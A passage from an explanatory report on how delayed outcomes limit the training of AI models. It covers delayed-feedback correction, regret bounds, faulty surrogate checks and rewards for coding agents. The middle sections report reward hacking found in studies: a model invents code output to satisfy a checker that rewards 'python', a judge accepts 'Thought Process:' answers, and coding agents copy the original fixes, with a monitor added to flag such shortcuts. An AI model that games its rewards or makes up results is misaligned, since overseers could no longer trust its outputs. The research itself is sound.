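| 1 month | 98% | 39% |
| 1 year | 84% | 29% |
| 2 years | 75% | 20% |
| 5 years | 63% | 5% |

In effect, training counts a case that has been silent for a year as 29% of a yes and 71% of a no.

Of 1,000 cases that are a year old, about 157 will have turned positive. From these, Chapelle's model correctly estimates p at 40% if it uses the true λ of 0.5. With a λ of 0.25, it would estimate p at 71% from the same 157 positives. Only the timing of the positives could show which λ is right, and it hardly differs. About 88 would arrive in the first six months if λ is 0.5 and about 84 if it is 0.25, a difference smaller than the chance variation of about 6. The developer therefore needs some older cases to estimate λ.

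Chapelle's model assumes that the true probability stays fixed over time, as Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) note in *Display advertising*. That is reasonable for a month of ads but doubtful over two years in which a developer replaces its model five times. On data from the advertising company Criteo, they found that fitting Chapelle's model often failed in the first two weeks, when few purchases had arrived. Their own method first counts every case without a recorded purchase as a negative, then corrects for the missing positives, and it ran about 21 times faster. Chapelle's model also assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, which is often wrong according to Yoshikawa and Imai (2018). In *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, they got better predictions by estimating the distribution's shape from the data.

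Twitter trained its ad model without waiting to see whether users would click. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that a delay of even five minutes in updating the model could be very damaging. Twitter therefore recorded each ad as a no as soon as a user saw it, and again as a yes if the user clicked. If 40 of 100 users click, the record contains 100 noes and 40 yeses, so a model trained on it without correction would predict a click rate of 29%. Dividing the yeses by the noes recovers the 40%. In live tests, the best corrected methods earned 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests than the uncorrected one.

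These corrections make good use of early results but can't replace late ones. After a month without a result, the chance that a case will be positive has fallen only from 40% to 39%, so the newest cases provide almost no information about how good the newest model is.

### What delay costs a learner

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, work out how much delay increases the *regret* of a program that makes a series of decisions and learns from the results. Regret is how much more reward the best fixed choice would have earned than the program did.

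If each option has a constant success rate, delay adds a fixed amount to the regret:

regret ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ · Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best one, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of outcomes for option i that are outstanding at once. Suppose a company chooses between two methods for 1,000 cases a month, and one of them succeeds 10 percentage points less often. With a two-year delay, at most 24,000 outcomes are outstanding, so the company loses at most 2,400 successes because of the delay. This loss doesn't grow if the company continues for decades, and it is smaller if the company makes fewer decisions before the first outcomes arrive.

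Delay increases regret more if the success rates can change in any way, as if an opponent chose them. Joulani and colleagues' method for this case runs several copies of the learner and gives each new decision to a copy that isn't waiting for a result. With one decision a month and a delay of 24 months, it needs 25 copies, and each makes about five decisions in ten years. If regret without delay grows as the square root of the number of decisions, it reaches about 11 after ten years without delay and 55 with it. Joulani and colleagues haven't proved that delay must multiply regret this way when the learner sees results only for the options it chose. Training a language model is probably somewhere between this case and one with fixed success rates, since some tasks stay the same for years and others change with every version.

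*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) also shows an added loss when success rates are constant. This loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, so it stays modest even when there are many.

Outcomes that never arrive are a bigger problem. Joulani and colleagues assume that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, and their bound for random delays needs a finite average delay, which doesn't exist if π is below 1. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) covers outcomes that never arrive and can't be told apart from late ones, but assumes that the learner knows the distribution of delays. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, allows delays that depend on the outcome and may be infinite. In Han's analysis, the added regret depends on how long it takes for more than a share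 1 − Δ of the worse option's outcomes to arrive. If the worse option is 10 points worse, more than 90% of its outcomes must eventually arrive. Otherwise the missing outcomes could hide the whole difference, as in the worst-case bounds.

### Quick checks with consistent errors

Waiting for outcomes allows so few rounds of training that developers mostly train on something they can check early. This early measure is a surrogate outcome, and it needs the same validation as a surrogate outcome in medicine. The harm from its errors depends on whether they follow a pattern.

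*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checks and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. If a check accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones at random, the reward signal shrinks to J = 1 − a − b of its original size. When the two rates are equal, J is the 2c − 1 multiplier used earlier to compare tasks. In one of the studies, a model trained with 40% of the rewards reversed (J = 0.2) still rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed with 30% reversed. At J = 0.2, measuring a difference equally well takes roughly 1/J² = 25 times as many cases, which is practical when each check takes seconds.

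Egashira and colleagues studied errors that follow a pattern. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a program that had the right answers and made errors the researchers had built in. Each of the 500 training steps covered 64 questions, with four answers to each. The table shows the share of new sums that the models got right after training.

| Error built into the check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
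|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
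| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When rewarded for using "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of its answers and mostly still did the sum. When rewarded for "python", it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output, such as −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers containing the word were better or worse than average to begin with. How common the phrase was at the start also mattered. OLMo's answers containing "let me verify" and those containing "reason step by" were worse than average by similar amounts. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of answers, and rewarding it did no harm. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8%, and the model trained on that reward repeated its instructions over and over and got 2% right.

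A check's average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well the trained model will do. When the researchers narrowed the accepted range to cover near misses on only one side of the right answer, the check made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse.

Using the true answers at every tenth step mostly fixed the runs that had levelled off, but the "python" run still collapsed and needed them at every second step. On a slow task, the true answer is the outcome, which arrives late. With true answers at every tenth step, 50 of the 500 steps would need real outcomes. If each of those steps had to wait two years for its own outcome, the waits would add up to 100 years.

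Egashira and colleagues chose the errors by hand and used a simple task, though they found the same pattern in a model with 32 billion parameters. Natural errors can have similar effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a language model judged the answers, and 94% of the answers became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

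### Rewards for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* covers a more realistic case, in which a coding agent has to fix a problem in a real project and earns a reward if the project's tests pass. Since the tasks come from past changes on GitHub, an agent can sometimes find the original fix and copy it. Agents retrieved the solution this way in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those passed the tests, compared with 60% overall.

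The Qwen Team added a monitor that checks the log of each attempt, including its commands, network use and edits, and lowers the reward if it finds a known shortcut. After each stretch of training, another AI agent reviews a sample of attempts for new shortcuts and adds them to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three coding benchmarks.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
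|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total fell by about 8 points, so someone who looked only at the test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. However, the 60.5% may be too high, because the monitor also decides which passes count as free of shortcuts, and any shortcut it misses raises the figure.

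The team also trained models on the company's own engineers' replies to a coding assistant. An AI judge labelled 535,737 exchanges. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Training on them raised scores on five internal benchmarks, one by 13.3 points. The replies come quickly, but they reflect only problems that the user can see. If a defect takes a year to surface, the reply at the time was probably neutral, so it resembles one of Chapelle's silent cases.

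### Comparing the choices

| Choice | What the developer gets | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outcome | The truth about the model's own answers | Five rounds in ten years, and results that describe old versions |
| Train on an early surrogate | Hundreds of rounds a day | Consistent errors, which more training makes worse |
| Shorten the task | True outcomes within weeks | The skill may not carry over to the long version |
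| Pay for faster resolution | True outcomes sooner, if the delay comes from effort | The cost, and no help where the delay is pure waiting |
| Rely on judges | A verdict on any answer at once | Judges share mistakes, and models can learn to exploit them |

*Impatient Bandits* (2025) compares two extremes to show how much early signs of an outcome can help. If the signs are uninformative, the learner has to guess until the first real rewards arrive. In a ten-year programme with a two-year delay, that is a fifth of the time. If the signs are perfect, the learner does as well as it would with no delay.

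Paying for outcomes can be feasible when they are slow because determining them takes work. Getting true verdicts at every tenth step of a training run like Egashira and colleagues' would require judging 12,800 answers. If each answer took two hours of a $50-an-hour judge's time, the total cost would be $1.28 million. If all four answers to a question share one outcome, as in forecasting, judges would need to settle only 3,200 questions, for $320,000.

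Language models are much cheaper as judges, but they tend to make the same mistakes as each other, as they did on prediction markets. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together are worth about two independent votes. Judges can also become less reliable as the model they are training improves. One judge's rate of catching wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them got stronger. Cai and colleagues use a language model to recheck only the answers that a simple rule has rejected. This recovers right answers that the rule missed, but it can also accept wrong ones, an error that Egashira and colleagues found more dangerous than rejecting right ones.

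Developers can combine these choices by training on the quick check, holding back some cases until the true outcomes arrive, and then comparing the check's results with those outcomes. The comparison comes too late for the model that gave the answers, but it shows whether the check is good enough to use on the next model.

### Whether skill carries over to slow tasks

The delay in outcomes would matter much less if training on quickly checked tasks also improved judgement on slow ones, such as choosing which research to pursue. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a talk at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, gives reasons to doubt this. It contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions, where checks are weak or delayed. It also reports that agents could automate only about 2.5% of the paid freelance projects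 in one test. But clients can judge a freelance project when they receive it, so that result doesn't show that delay is what limits the agents. The talk also promotes Scale AI's own training environments.

The best argument that training on quick tasks carries over to slow ones is that slow tasks contain many quick ones. A research project involves code and calculations that a program can check, and the project fails if any of them is wrong. For example, a project might have nine such steps and one judgement about what to study, and succeed only if all ten go right.

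| Success rate on each quick step | Whole project, if judgement improves at the same rate | Whole project, if judgement stays at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 97% | 74% | 23% |
| 99% | 90% | 27% |

The quick steps improve steadily, but at first the success rate on whole projects is low and almost the same whether or not that improvement carries over to judgement. A low success rate on whole projects is therefore weak evidence against carry-over. The two cases separate later, because without better judgement the project can never succeed more than 30% of the time. To tell them apart early, researchers have to score judgement separately.

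Mule and colleagues' test on pairs of research ideas comes close to this. Without special training, GPT-5 did better than an arbitrary rule on the main set. That looks like carried-over judgement, but the model may have seen the published results in its training text. On newer papers from other fields, it did no better than an arbitrary rule.

Training on quick checks can also make a model worse at other tasks. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which training a small model with a faulty checker cut its score on a general test of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. By contrast, a forecasting model that Turtel and colleagues trained on generated questions also improved on questions written by people, but the answers to its training questions took only days to weeks to arrive.

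A cleaner experiment would start with two copies of one model, give only one extra training on tasks that can be checked quickly, and freeze both. Both would then answer the same questions about slow outcomes, and their scores two years later would show whether the extra training had helped. By then the developer would be about five versions further on, but the result would still help it decide how to train the next one.
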